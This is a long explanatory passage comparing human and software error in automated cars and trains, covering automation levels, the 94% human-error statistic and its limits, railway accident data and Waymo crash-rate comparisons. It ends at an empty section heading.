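# Human Error and Software Error in Self-Driving Cars and Automated Trains, and the Hazards of Shared Control

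## How control is divided between people and machines in cars and trains

Driving automation is the use of sensors, computers and software to do some or all of the work of driving a vehicle. Railways used it long before it reached public roads. Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically between stations since 1968, with a member of staff in the cab, and the city's Docklands Light Railway opened as a driverless system in 1987. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body.

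Makers and operators often present self-driving cars and automated trains as a way to remove human error. That claim raises three questions: whether accidents fall when the driver is removed, how the software fails in situations it wasn't built or trained for, and what goes wrong when control passes between a machine and a person. The answers depend on which tasks the person and the machine are each doing at a given moment, and cars and trains divide those tasks differently.

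### Levels on the road and grades on the railway

Engineers and regulators sort automated cars by the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from SAE International, a body of automotive and aerospace engineers. Level 0 means no automation, and Level 5 means a car that can drive itself wherever a typically skilled person could. The levels differ in how they divide three jobs between the driver and the machine: controlling steering and speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, and acting as the fallback when the system breaks down or reaches the edge of its operational design domain. This domain is the set of conditions, including roads, weather and speeds, for which the maker designed the system. It can be as narrow as slow traffic on a freeway in fair weather. From Level 3 upwards, the machine, called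 an automated driving system (ADS), does all of the driving while it is switched on.

Railways have their own scale, the grades of automation (GoA), from the international standard IEC 62267. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from the British regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, on trains with no staff aboard, reproduces the scale function by function. From GoA1 upwards, technical systems keep trains apart and on a safe route even when a person drives. Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes the train if it goes too fast or too far.

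| | Who moves the vehicle | Who watches the way ahead | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver, at once |
| Level 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person in the driver's seat, on request |
| Level 4, high automation | System | System | System |
| GoA1 | Driver, within ATP limits | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | System between stations, with a driver responsible | Driver | Driver |
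| GoA3 | System | System | Staff on board |
| GoA4 | System | System | System and control-room staff |

Level 2 and GoA2 divide control in similar ways. General Motors and Ford both sell Level 2 systems that steer and hold speed while the driver watches the road. These systems can recognise only some of the events that need a response, so the driver has to catch the rest. At GoA2, automatic train operation (ATO) accelerates and brakes the train between stations while the driver looks out for people and obstacles on the track and takes charge of the doors. The British table still makes staff responsible for acceleration and braking at GoA2, with a note that technical systems may do the work, so, as at Level 2, the machine acts and the person is responsible. But the GoA2 driver also has the protection of ATP. If his attention wanders, he may miss a trespasser, but the train should still stop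 short of the one in front, whereas a Level 2 driver has no comparable guarantee.

At Level 3 the person no longer has to watch and only has to be able to respond when alerted. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without monitoring it. When the system nears its limits, it issues a takeover request and must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. If nobody does, the vehicle may brake to a stop in its own path. No grade on the railway scale relies on a person who was free to look away to take over a moving train within seconds. Level 3 cars are very rare, as IIHS noted in July 2026, and Level 5 cars do not exist.

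At Level 4 the system provides its own fallback, so anyone in the driver's seat may sleep. The nearest railway grade is GoA4. SAE International counts airport shuttles and people movers on enclosed tracks, which have existed for many decades, as Level 4 vehicles. A driverless taxi in San Francisco is also Level 4, but its operational design domain is open streets rather than a fixed course behind barriers. GoA4 railways still have controllers, and driverless car fleets still use remote assistance, in which a person at a distance advises the vehicle while it controls its own motion.

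The manufacturer assigns a system's level according to what the system is meant to do, and no test can confirm it. SAE International defines the levels by the role each party is expected to play, regardless of how well they play it, so a person who falls asleep at Level 3 is still officially the fallback. A Level 4 prototype with a test driver aboard also counts as Level 4, although that driver does the same job as someone driving a Level 2 car. Anyone comparing crash figures by level has to account for this.

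The industry has started to use the label "L2++" for systems that can drive a whole city trip under supervision. The standard rules out fractional levels such as 2.5 and does not define levels with plus signs. A car with such a system is at Level 2 because a human must watch it for the whole trip, even if they rarely need to do anything.

### Protection, driving and the safe stop

Railway engineers separate driving from protection. Automatic train operation (ATO) drives the train. Automatic train protection (ATP) limits how fast and how far it may go, and can override the human driver or ATO. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Automatic Train Protection (ATP) Cut Out Inspection* (2026) cites the rulebook of Metrorail, the Washington metro, which defines ATP as preventing two trains from occupying the same controlled segment of track, enforcing speed restrictions, and letting a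 train through a junction only once the route is set and locked. An earlier audit (Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, 2024) lists other protections in the wider train control system, including broken-rail detection and work-zone protection. A fault in ATO may make a train late or carry it past its platform, but as long as ATP works, the fault should not cause a collision with another train.

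ATP relies on information about where the trains are. The older method of locating them is the track circuit, an electrical signal in the rails that changes when a train's wheels connect the two rails. In communications-based train control (CBTC), trains report their positions by radio and computers calculate how far each may safely go. Under both methods, a train stops when information is missing. On the original Victoria line trains, a break in the safety signal from the rails tripped a valve that applied the brakes. On Metrorail, a constant speed command of 0 mph stops a train in both manual and automatic mode, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on a 2009 collision near the Fort Totten station.

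Stopping works as a safe default because the system keeps following trains out of the stretch of track a halted train occupies, but it can do this only while it detects the halted train. At Fort Totten, the track circuit failed to detect a stopped train, the train behind kept receiving commands to proceed, and nine people died in the collision. Even when detection works, stopping can endanger the people on board. The Office of Rail and Road wants operators to have an evacuation plan prepared for every part of a GoA4 line and to avoid keeping passengers on a stationary train for long. Under its guidance, if a passenger sets off an alarm between stations, controllers direct the train to the next suitable point or station, where help can reach it.

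People also decide whether to restart a driverless train after obstacle detection has stopped it. Before the train moves, an authorised person should record the suspected cause, how it was resolved and that it is safe to continue.

A car that stops in its lane on a motorway has no closed stretch of road behind it, so its safety depends on whether the drivers who come up behind notice in time. SAE International calls the end point of a fallback a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Its standard allows the car to stop where it is or to leave the traffic lanes first. Leaving the lanes is usually better but much harder, because the car must keep steering and sensing after part of it has failed. Designers provide backup power supplies and duplicate computers so that it can.

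Automatic emergency braking is the closest thing most cars have to ATP, but the two are only loosely comparable. SAE International excludes emergency braking from its levels of driving automation because it intervenes only momentarily and doesn't change the driver's role. Emergency braking also acts when sensors detect an obstacle, whereas ATP lets a train proceed only on evidence that the track ahead is clear. Cars could hardly move in city traffic if they had to wait for that kind of evidence.

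### Hand-written and learned software

The rules that ATP enforces are well suited to hand-written software. Engineers can specify how to determine whether a segment is occupied, whether points are locked, and what distance a train needs to stop from a given speed. They can then write code to match, and have independent assessors check it against the specification. Sometimes they also prove mathematically that the code satisfies the specification, though such a proof cannot show that the specification covers everything that will happen. How strict this process is depends on the safety integrity level, a scale from 1 to 4 on which 4 applies to the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. For a GoA4 railway, the Office of Rail and Road points to the European standards EN 50126 and EN 50129 for the risk analysis, and expects the technical system to be at least as safe as the people it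 replaces.

Nobody can write that specification for open roads. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how developers first tried to get around this with a chain of modules: perception to classify objects, prediction to estimate where those objects would go, planning to choose a path, and control to turn the path into steering and braking. Engineers tuned each module by hand and added rules for awkward cases, but new cases kept appearing. Some modules, particularly perception, could use learned software, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of hand-written rules.

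The newer approach trains one network to turn sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, from 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written driving rules with such a network. The network first learns to imitate recorded human driving, which gives it ordinary competence and human habits. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network according to a score based on measures such as wider safety margins and fewer interventions. They concentrate on rare events, some collected from the fleet and some created in simulation.

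Nebot and Berrio Perez favour this approach and argue that it copes better with unusual situations. They concede that poorly chosen scores and imperfect simulations can limit how reliably the gains carry over to real roads. Only tests and road experience can show how such software behaves when the road differs from its training data, a problem known as distribution shift.

The networks in these cars normally learn offline, at the developer, so the term "self-learning", which people sometimes use for the cars, is misleading. Cars in the fleet send back recordings, and engineers select the useful ones and retrain the network. They can test the new version on recorded drives before sending it out as an update. The network does not change between updates, so a car that handles a strange set of roadworks badly in the morning will handle it no better in the afternoon. Unlike human drivers, all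 cars with the same release have the same weaknesses, and one good update can remove a weakness from all of them.

### Human error and software error

Safety specialists classify human error by what went wrong in the person. A slip is a correct intention carried out badly, as when a driver means to brake but presses the accelerator. In a lapse of attention, the driver fails to notice something, or forgets it, because of a phone or tiredness. A mistake is a deliberate action based on a wrong judgement, such as pulling out into a gap that only looked big enough. A violation is knowingly breaking a rule, for example by speeding or driving drunk. Automation removes some of these errors more than others. IIHS president David Harkey named impairment, drowsiness and lapses in attention as the weaknesses of human drivers, and a computer has none of these, but it can still misjudge a gap.

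Software errors differ in where the fault entered. A coding fault is a departure from the specification, such as a wrong unit in a braking formula, and careful testing or proof can catch it. When a requirement is wrong or missing, the fault is in the specification itself, so proving that the code meets the specification doesn't help. Learned software can also generalise wrongly from data, when a network has picked up a pattern that worked in training but fails in a new situation. There may be no faulty line of code to find, so engineers have to discover the error from the car's behaviour and correct it through further training.

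These categories help sort the evidence, but they overlap because people design, maintain and supervise the machines. A missing software requirement, for example, is also somebody's mistake. The immediate cause at Fort Totten was a spurious electrical signal in the track circuit, but the NTSB also found failures by the manufacturer and the metro. The manufacturer had not provided a maintenance plan that would have detected such signals. The metro had devised a better circuit test after two near-collisions in 2005 but had not made sure that anyone used it, and none of the technicians whom investigators interviewed was familiar with it.

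In a smaller case on the same metro, four trains in turn lost their speed commands at Capitol South station on the evening of 18 February 2026. The controller let each operator cut out ATP so the train could move. For the first train, the controller followed the rules, emptying it of passengers and limiting it to 15 mph, but the next three left with passengers aboard and no instruction to keep to restricted speed. A Washington Metrorail Safety Commission inspector also found that the rulebook contained conflicting instructions about how much clear track such a train needs and how fast it may go. The inspection records show no injuries. An investigator could accurately classify the incident as equipment failure, controller error or bad rule-writing.

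## What crash-cause records say about human error

An incident like the one at Capitol South can be attributed to several causes, but a crash database usually records only one. The best-known statistic in the debate over self-driving cars, that human error causes about 94% of road crashes, comes from such a database. The Washington Traffic Safety Commission, a state agency, cites the figure and describes eliminating driver errors as the main motivation for automated vehicles.

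### The survey behind the 94% figure

In 2005 Congress authorised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, to study how crashes begin. The survey ran until the end of 2007. The 94% figure comes from a two-page summary by the statistician Santokh Singh, NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015). It covers 5,470 crashes, weighted to represent about 2.19 million across the country. Researchers assigned the "critical reason" to a driver in 94% of them (±2.2%), to a vehicle in 2% and to the road or weather in 2%, and the reason was unknown in the other 2%.

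For NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a report to Congress, researchers monitored police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before the police cleared it. At the scene, they interviewed drivers and witnesses and inspected the vehicles and the road. They included a crash only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance had been sent, and at least one car or other light vehicle needed towing. The survey therefore leaves out minor collisions and crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when a larger share of drivers are drunk or sleepy.

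The researchers then described each crash as a simple chain of events. The critical event was whatever made the collision unavoidable, such as a car drifting over the lane line. The critical reason was the immediate reason for that event, often the last failure in the chain. The researchers normally chose one critical reason per crash, and NHTSA acknowledges that this choice can be subjective. They listed other circumstances as associated factors, without deciding whether those had contributed to the crash.

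Three of the report's worked examples show how much depends on this choice. In heavy rain, a woman in a pickup truck tried to overtake a minivan, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. Her rear tyres had 1/32 of an inch of tread left, less than a millimetre. The researcher coded the critical reason as driving too fast for the conditions and listed the tyres as an associated factor. Another driver turned left across the path of an oncoming car that she could hardly see because of headlight glare, and the researcher coded the critical reason as a misjudged gap. A third drove past a stop sign that leaves and branches had completely covered. The researcher assigned the critical reason to the road, so this crash fell outside the 94%.

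Singh's summary warns that the critical reason is not meant as the cause of the crash, or as a finding of fault against driver, vehicle or environment. Singh also notes that nobody inspected the vehicles in detail, so researchers mostly recorded defects visible from outside, such as worn tyres. The 2% for vehicles may therefore be unreliable. People often overlook these warnings. For example, a resident of Weston, Maine, who sent the summary to the state legislature in support of a bill, wrote that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and that no data suggest vehicle inspections make roads safer.

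### From attributing a crash to preventing it

A single crash can be preventable in several ways. Good tyres might have kept the pickup on the road, and so might a slower driver. The shares of crashes preventable by better drivers, better cars and better roads can therefore add up to far more than 100%. The popular inference that automation will prevent 94% of crashes, because human error accounts for 94% of them, treats the last link in the causal chain as the only one. The coding can also understate what automation might do. A car with a stored map of stop signs might have stopped at the hidden one, although the survey attributes that crash to the road.

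The inference also assumes that the new driver makes no errors. Suppose that automated cars avoid a fraction *p* of the crashes coded to human drivers, and have new crashes of their own equal to a fraction *n* of the old total. If the other 6% stay as they were, the crashes that remain are

1 − 0.94*p* + *n*

as a fraction of the old total. To get a 94% reduction, *p* has to be 1 and *n* has to be 0. With *p* at 0.7 and *n* at 0.1, values chosen only for illustration, crashes fall by about 56%. The survey can't supply either number, because it recorded what human drivers did between 2005 and 2007 and contains nothing about how a computer would have driven.

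An automated car that never made an error could still crash because of someone else's. About 69% of the crashes in the survey involved more than one vehicle, and researchers normally assigned the critical reason to only one of the vehicles. An automated car might sometimes avoid a crash when another driver makes a mistake, but it can do little to avoid being hit from behind while waiting at a red light.

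### Which errors a computer would avoid

Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of IIHS re-examined the survey's case files in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020) to see how many crashes self-driving cars would prevent if their only advantages over human drivers were better perception and no risk of drunkenness or sleep. They sorted the driver-related factors into five types. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) gives examples of each.

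| Type of error | Examples | Share of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving | Distraction, blocked view, recognising a hazard too late | 23% (with no other type of error) |
| Incapacitation | Alcohol, drugs, illness, sleep | 10% |
| Predicting | Misjudging a gap or what another driver will do | 17% |
| Planning and deciding | Driving too fast for conditions, following too closely, illegal manoeuvres | 41% |
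| Execution and performance | Wrong evasive manoeuvre, overcorrecting | 23% |

The last three rows overlap because many crashes involved several errors. Mueller and colleagues counted only the crashes in the first two rows, 33% of the total, as preventable by better perception and avoiding incapacitation, so the other 67% could remain.

That estimate rests on favourable assumptions about the technology: every vehicle on the road drives itself, the sensors work perfectly and the systems never malfunction. It also rests on the unfavourable assumption that the cars take the same risks as people. Speeding played a part in 23% of the crashes and illegal manoeuvres in 15%. Mueller and colleagues regard these as driver preferences, which a manufacturer might reproduce to please passengers in a hurry.

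The industry objected to this second assumption. Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies and advocacy groups, replied on the day IIHS announced the results. PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020) argues that developers can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws. It adds the 38% of crashes involving those behaviours to the 34% that news reports gave as the IIHS result, for a total of 72%. Axios's *Between the lines on a recent self-driving car study* quotes PAVE as comparing the study to "saying that a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". According to Automotive Fleet's *Industry Group Disputes IIHS Study on Life-Saving Potential of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), PAVE also said that no developer had even hinted at letting riders trade safety for speed.

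PAVE is right that a computer does not need to speed, and the 33% is not a forecast of what automated cars will do. In CarSifu's *Self-driving cars could only prevent a third of US crashes, study shows*, Jessica Cicchino, one of the IIHS researchers, described the more modest aim of showing that self-driving cars won't bring massive safety benefits unless developers deal with the other errors.

The 72% figure has weaknesses too. The sum is correct only if no crash involved both speeding and an illegal manoeuvre, and if none of these crashes would have happened anyway through some other error. Choosing a safe speed is also harder than obeying the speed limit. A car programmed to obey the posted limit could still go too fast for heavy rain on worn tyres, as the pickup driver did. PAVE's statement is about preventing road deaths, but the study counted crashes, from a survey in which only 0.8%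 of the drivers involved were killed.

Both percentages are estimates for a hypothetical fleet, and neither accounts for new kinds of crash. Data from real fleets are now available, and IIHS reported in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. That result can't settle the 2020 argument, because Waymo's cars share the streets of a few cities with human drivers, while IIHS's earlier estimate is for a whole country without human drivers.

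### What railway records count

European railway statistics sort accidents mainly by what happened and to whom, so they contain no figure directly comparable to the 94%. They do show how many accidents a train driver, human or automatic, could do little to prevent. Eurostat's *Railway safety statistics in the EU* (2025) lists 1,507 significant accidents in 2024. Significant accidents involve a moving train and kill or seriously injure someone, do significant damage or cause extensive disruption. In 815 (54%), a moving train hit or otherwise injured a person, typically someone who had no permission to be on the track. Another 345 (23%) happened at level crossings. Collisions and fires made up 170, derailments 63 and other types 114.

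The deaths were even more unevenly distributed. Of the 750 people killed, 492 were on railway premises without authorisation, 191 were using level crossings and 16 were passengers. Eurostat counts suicides separately and recorded 2,357.

An American crash researcher would probably attribute the critical reason for most of these accidents to a human too, but that human would be the trespasser or the motorist on the crossing. Replacing the train driver would not change what either of them does. An automated system may occasionally help by reacting faster, but a train at speed needs a long distance to stop. Some of the level-crossing collisions might be easier to prevent by automating the car, if it reliably obeyed the crossing signals.

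Excluding level-crossing accidents and those in which trains hit people leaves 347 accidents, which make up 23% of the total and account for about 2% of the deaths. These shares are a rough upper limit on what a replacement driver could affect directly. The true shares must be smaller, because track, equipment and weather also cause collisions and derailments. The limit can change sharply from year to year. In 2023 a single crash at Tempi in Greece killed 49 passengers, about nine in ten of all passengers killed on EU railways that year.

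Britain shows a similar pattern. The Office of Rail and Road's *Rail safety* (2025) records the accidental deaths of 22 trespassers, 14 passengers or other members of the public and two railway workers in the year to March 2025. RSSB, the rail industry's standards body, counted 20 potentially high-risk train accidents in the same period, 13 of them involving passenger trains. Of those 13, five were collisions with road vehicles at level crossings, four were collisions with the buffers at the end of the line, two were derailments and two were other collisions. The most serious accident of the year, according to the Office of Rail and Road, was a head-on collision at Talerddig in Wales, which killed a passenger. Driving might have contributed to the eight accidents away from crossings, but their type alone doesn't show whether it did.

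The driver errors that most worry railway engineers, passing a red signal and going too fast, hardly appear in these totals because most of them end without an accident. RSSB counted 306 red signal overruns in 2024–25, 6% more than the year before. Slippery rails rather than inattentive drivers may have caused some of these, and the Office of Rail and Road has raised the need to record causes more consistently. It noted that high-risk overruns had stayed fairly stable while the total rose. In its July 2026 review, the regulator described overspeeding as one of the railway's most significant and insufficiently controlled risks. A count of past accidents can understate the danger of such errors, since one bad overrun can kill dozens of people. But ATP is designed to prevent both errors whoever is driving, so a railway can tackle them without removing the driver.

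Other accidents have little to do with driving. After a freight train derailed at Audenshaw, near Manchester, in September 2024, the Office of Rail and Road found shortcomings in the track's maintenance. The regulator also names failures of earthworks such as embankments, which often happen in bad weather, as the next major source of harm after level crossings.

American freight railways sort their accidents by cause. In *What Causes Freight Train Derailments?*, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), an industry body, lists track defects and equipment failures as the most common causes of derailments. Most of these derailments happen at low speed in yards and rarely injure anyone. AAR's *Safety Record Fact Sheet* (2026) gives changes over time but not each cause's share of accidents. In 2025 accidents from human factors fell by 19.7%, those from equipment by 12.1% and those from track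 by 7.7%. Since 2005 human-factor accidents have fallen by 41%, with crews still aboard the trains, and track-caused accidents by 53%. "Human factors" covers yard workers who leave points wrongly set as well as drivers, so the category overstates what a computer in the cab could prevent.

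## Crash rates of driverless cars compared with human drivers

Crash-cause records describe how people drive. To find out how often a car with no driver crashes, researchers count the crashes of a working fleet, divide by the miles it has driven, and compare the result with the rate for human drivers. If the fleet has *C* crashes in *M* miles, and human drivers have *c* crashes in *m* miles, the rate ratio is

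(*C* ÷ *M*) ÷ (*c* ÷ *m*)

A ratio of 0.32 means 68% fewer crashes per mile for driverless cars than for human drivers. Most of the disagreement is about which crashes and which miles to count for each group.

### Matching crashes, miles and places

Since 2021, a NHTSA rule called the Standing General Order has required companies to report their automated vehicles' crashes. Until June 2025, it covered almost any physical contact. Data on human drivers' crashes come from police records, and drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or the damage exceeds a threshold, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona.

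The difference in which crashes get reported is big enough to reverse the result. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report that Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024, in about 50 million miles. That is 7.4 per million miles, against 4.1 police-reported crashes per million for human drivers in the same urban areas, so Waymo's cars appear to crash 83% more often. But most of the 372 were bumps and scrapes that nobody would normally report. After the researchers removed those, 64 crashes were left, and Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate.

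NHTSA has since raised its reporting threshold for property damage, and Waymo (2025) describes in its release notes how it incorporated the change into its data. Companies must still report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment.

Drivers also fail to report many crashes that they should, some of them to avoid higher insurance premiums. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. If so, the true number is the police count divided by 0.68, which is 47% higher. For crashes that only damage property, Waymo's published safety data include two different NHTSA estimates of the unreported share, 60% and 69.7%. That uncertainty is a good reason to compare injuries and airbag deployments rather than minor property damage.

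A less obvious mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a fleet car usually collides with a car from outside the fleet and so adds only one vehicle to the fleet's count. In 2022 American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the crash rate of 1.9 makes it look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

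Then there is the matter of where the cars drive. Busy city centres have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, and taxis spend much of their time in busy places. Waymo's researchers therefore divide each city into small areas and weight the human crash rate in each one by the share of Waymo's miles driven there:

benchmark = Σ (share of fleet miles in area *i*) × (human crash rate in area *i*)

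Suppose that human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in the centre of a city and 2 in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their city-wide average is 3. If a taxi fleet does 80% of its driving in the centre, its matched benchmark is 5.2, the rate human drivers would have with the same mix of driving. A fleet with 4 crashes per million miles therefore looks 33% worse than the average human driver, but its crash rate is 23% lower than that of people driving in the same places.

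The human mileage data are annual averages, so this weighting can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Waymo's established cities get hardly any snow, so the comparison doesn't cover winter driving.

All of these methods require the fleet's driverless mileage, counted separately from miles driven under supervision. No national rule requires companies to publish this figure, but Waymo does so voluntarily, which is why nearly all published crash rates for driverless cars are about Waymo.

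### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's current figures use the method from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by the company's own researchers. The paper covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and human crashes from state police records, matched the vehicle types, road types and locations, and compared three outcomes: any reported injury, an airbag deployment, and a suspected serious injury or death. Waymo's rate was significantly lower on all three. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly worse, though the rarer types had too few crashes to rule out a higher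 rate.

By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in five areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than its human benchmark, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 82% fewer with any injury. These results have been stable as the fleet has grown. The reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92% in Waymo's update at about 170 million miles and 94% in its update at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). But the totals are cumulative and combine every software version, so a release that performed worse than earlier ones would take time to show up.

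The percentages can be based on few crashes. For serious-injury crashes, Waymo reports a reduction of 94.8% before rounding, or 55 fewer crashes. Dividing 55 by 0.948 gives about 58 crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance, so Waymo had about 3. The rates by city suggest that one was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco. An exact 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of between about 85% and 99% from the 58 expected crashes.

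The evidence from a single city can be much weaker. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta and lists this as a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the human drivers would have had none about one time in seven. The total for serious injuries may also rise, because Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report.

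Crashes with any injury are common enough to break down by type. The expected number in this table is how many crashes average human drivers would have had over Waymo's mileage.

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
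| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. All the figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault, including those in which another driver hit a Waymo car from behind.

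Waymo's assessment of its own cars is open to bias, because it chose the benchmarks and reported the miles, and its researchers wrote the papers. But it is legally required to report the crashes, and its downloads list the federal report number of each one, so outsiders can check how it classified them. The most debatable adjustment is the one for unreported human crashes. Without it, the human injury rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries don't use this adjustment.

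The method also leaves out crashes that a vehicle causes without being touched. Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle, because police records leave out vehicles that were not hit. If a driverless car stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash does not count against Waymo. Human drivers who cause a crash this way are not counted either, and nobody knows which group does so more often.

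### Average drivers, sober drivers and taxi drivers

Waymo's human benchmark includes people who were drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones, so it is the right comparison for estimating how the number of crashes changes when Waymo's cars replace typical human driving. The comparison doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober and attentive person. Teoh and colleagues, whose benchmark also includes impaired and distracted drivers, say that beating the human average doesn't by itself make a deployment safe.

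A benchmark for sober drivers would require knowing how many miles sober people drive, which public records don't show, but we can estimate how much difference it could make. Incapacitated drivers accounted for 10% of crashes in the IIHS re-analysis of NHTSA's survey, which left out the early hours of the morning. Suppose they actually accounted for one in three injury crashes and drove almost no miles. Removing them would cut the human crash rate by a third, and Waymo's rate would still be about 73% lower. Waymo's advantage over drivers who are also never distracted would be smaller, but these records don't contain enough information to estimate it.

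Taxi drivers would be another natural comparison. In an early study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared the automated cars of Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' former driverless taxi company, with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. They found that automated cars with a test driver aboard crashed about as often as human drivers. They had data on only about one million driverless miles from Waymo and 750,000 from Cruise. Waymo says no public source yet gives crashes and mileage for ride-hail drivers across the range of outcomes the company uses.

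The comparison also leaves out freeways. Waymo has driven only limited distances on them without a driver, so its published benchmarks cover surface streets. Freeways and interstates accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied. Speeds are higher on freeways and stopping in a lane is more dangerous, so the reductions on city streets may not apply to them.

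### An independent count of Waymo's crashes

Teoh and colleagues read the companies' written accounts of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name on the side of the car. This method meant they did not have to estimate how many crashes people fail to report. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They excluded about a quarter of these because they had happened off public roads, had happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes. They judged 159 of the remaining 736, or 22%, to be reportable or possibly reportable.

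Waymo accounted for 89 of the 159 crashes, 64 of them in driverless operation. Those 64 amount to 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a rate ratio of 0.32 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, so its mix of cities differed from that of the human drivers, but adjusting for this barely changes the result. Weighting each city's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there gives about 192 expected crashes, and Waymo's 64 is 67% fewer.

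The weak point of the comparison is the judgement about which crashes people would report. The interval covers only chance variation, not mistakes in reading the accounts. The researchers excluded 308 crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars as too minor to report. Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate if about 128 of these, or two in five, were in fact reportable.

As a check, the researchers looked for signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. They conclude that their count is probably high. That doesn't quite follow, because those percentages work out to about 180 crashes with some police involvement, and they counted 159. If Waymo's driverless count were too low by the same proportion, its rate would be about 64% below the human rate instead of 68%.

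The results by city differ more between the two studies than the totals do.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | Waymo crashes in the second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% | 31 |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% | 25 |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% | 6 |
| Austin | −84% | +3% | 2 |
| Atlanta | −87% | not covered | not covered |

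In its announcement, IIHS rounds the Austin result to 4% higher than the human rate. That result is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city.

The two studies use very different benchmarks for San Francisco. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark for injury crashes is about 1.3 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.7 in Los Angeles, almost exactly the rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is about 4.6, while theirs is 1.3. Their figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, whereas Waymo weights its benchmark towards the streets its cars use. The true reduction in the city is therefore probably larger than 35%. Waymo's current injury crash rate in San Francisco,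 0.67 per million miles, is about 47% below even the lower benchmark.

Police around San Francisco may also record fewer minor crashes, which would make the overall human crash rate look too low. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human total there, compared with 29% in Phoenix. When Teoh and colleagues counted only injury crashes, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, although that figure is based on five crashes.

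The comparison may favour Waymo because nearly half of its reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. If Waymo's cars spend more time on slow streets, some of the difference in severity is due to the streets. The researchers couldn't adjust for this because nobody publishes mileage by speed limit.

Their study's coding and choice of benchmark were independent of Waymo, but it relied on Waymo's own accounts of its crashes and on mileage that Waymo supplied. If the mileage were wrong, both studies would be wrong in the same direction.

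### Who hits whom, and who is inside

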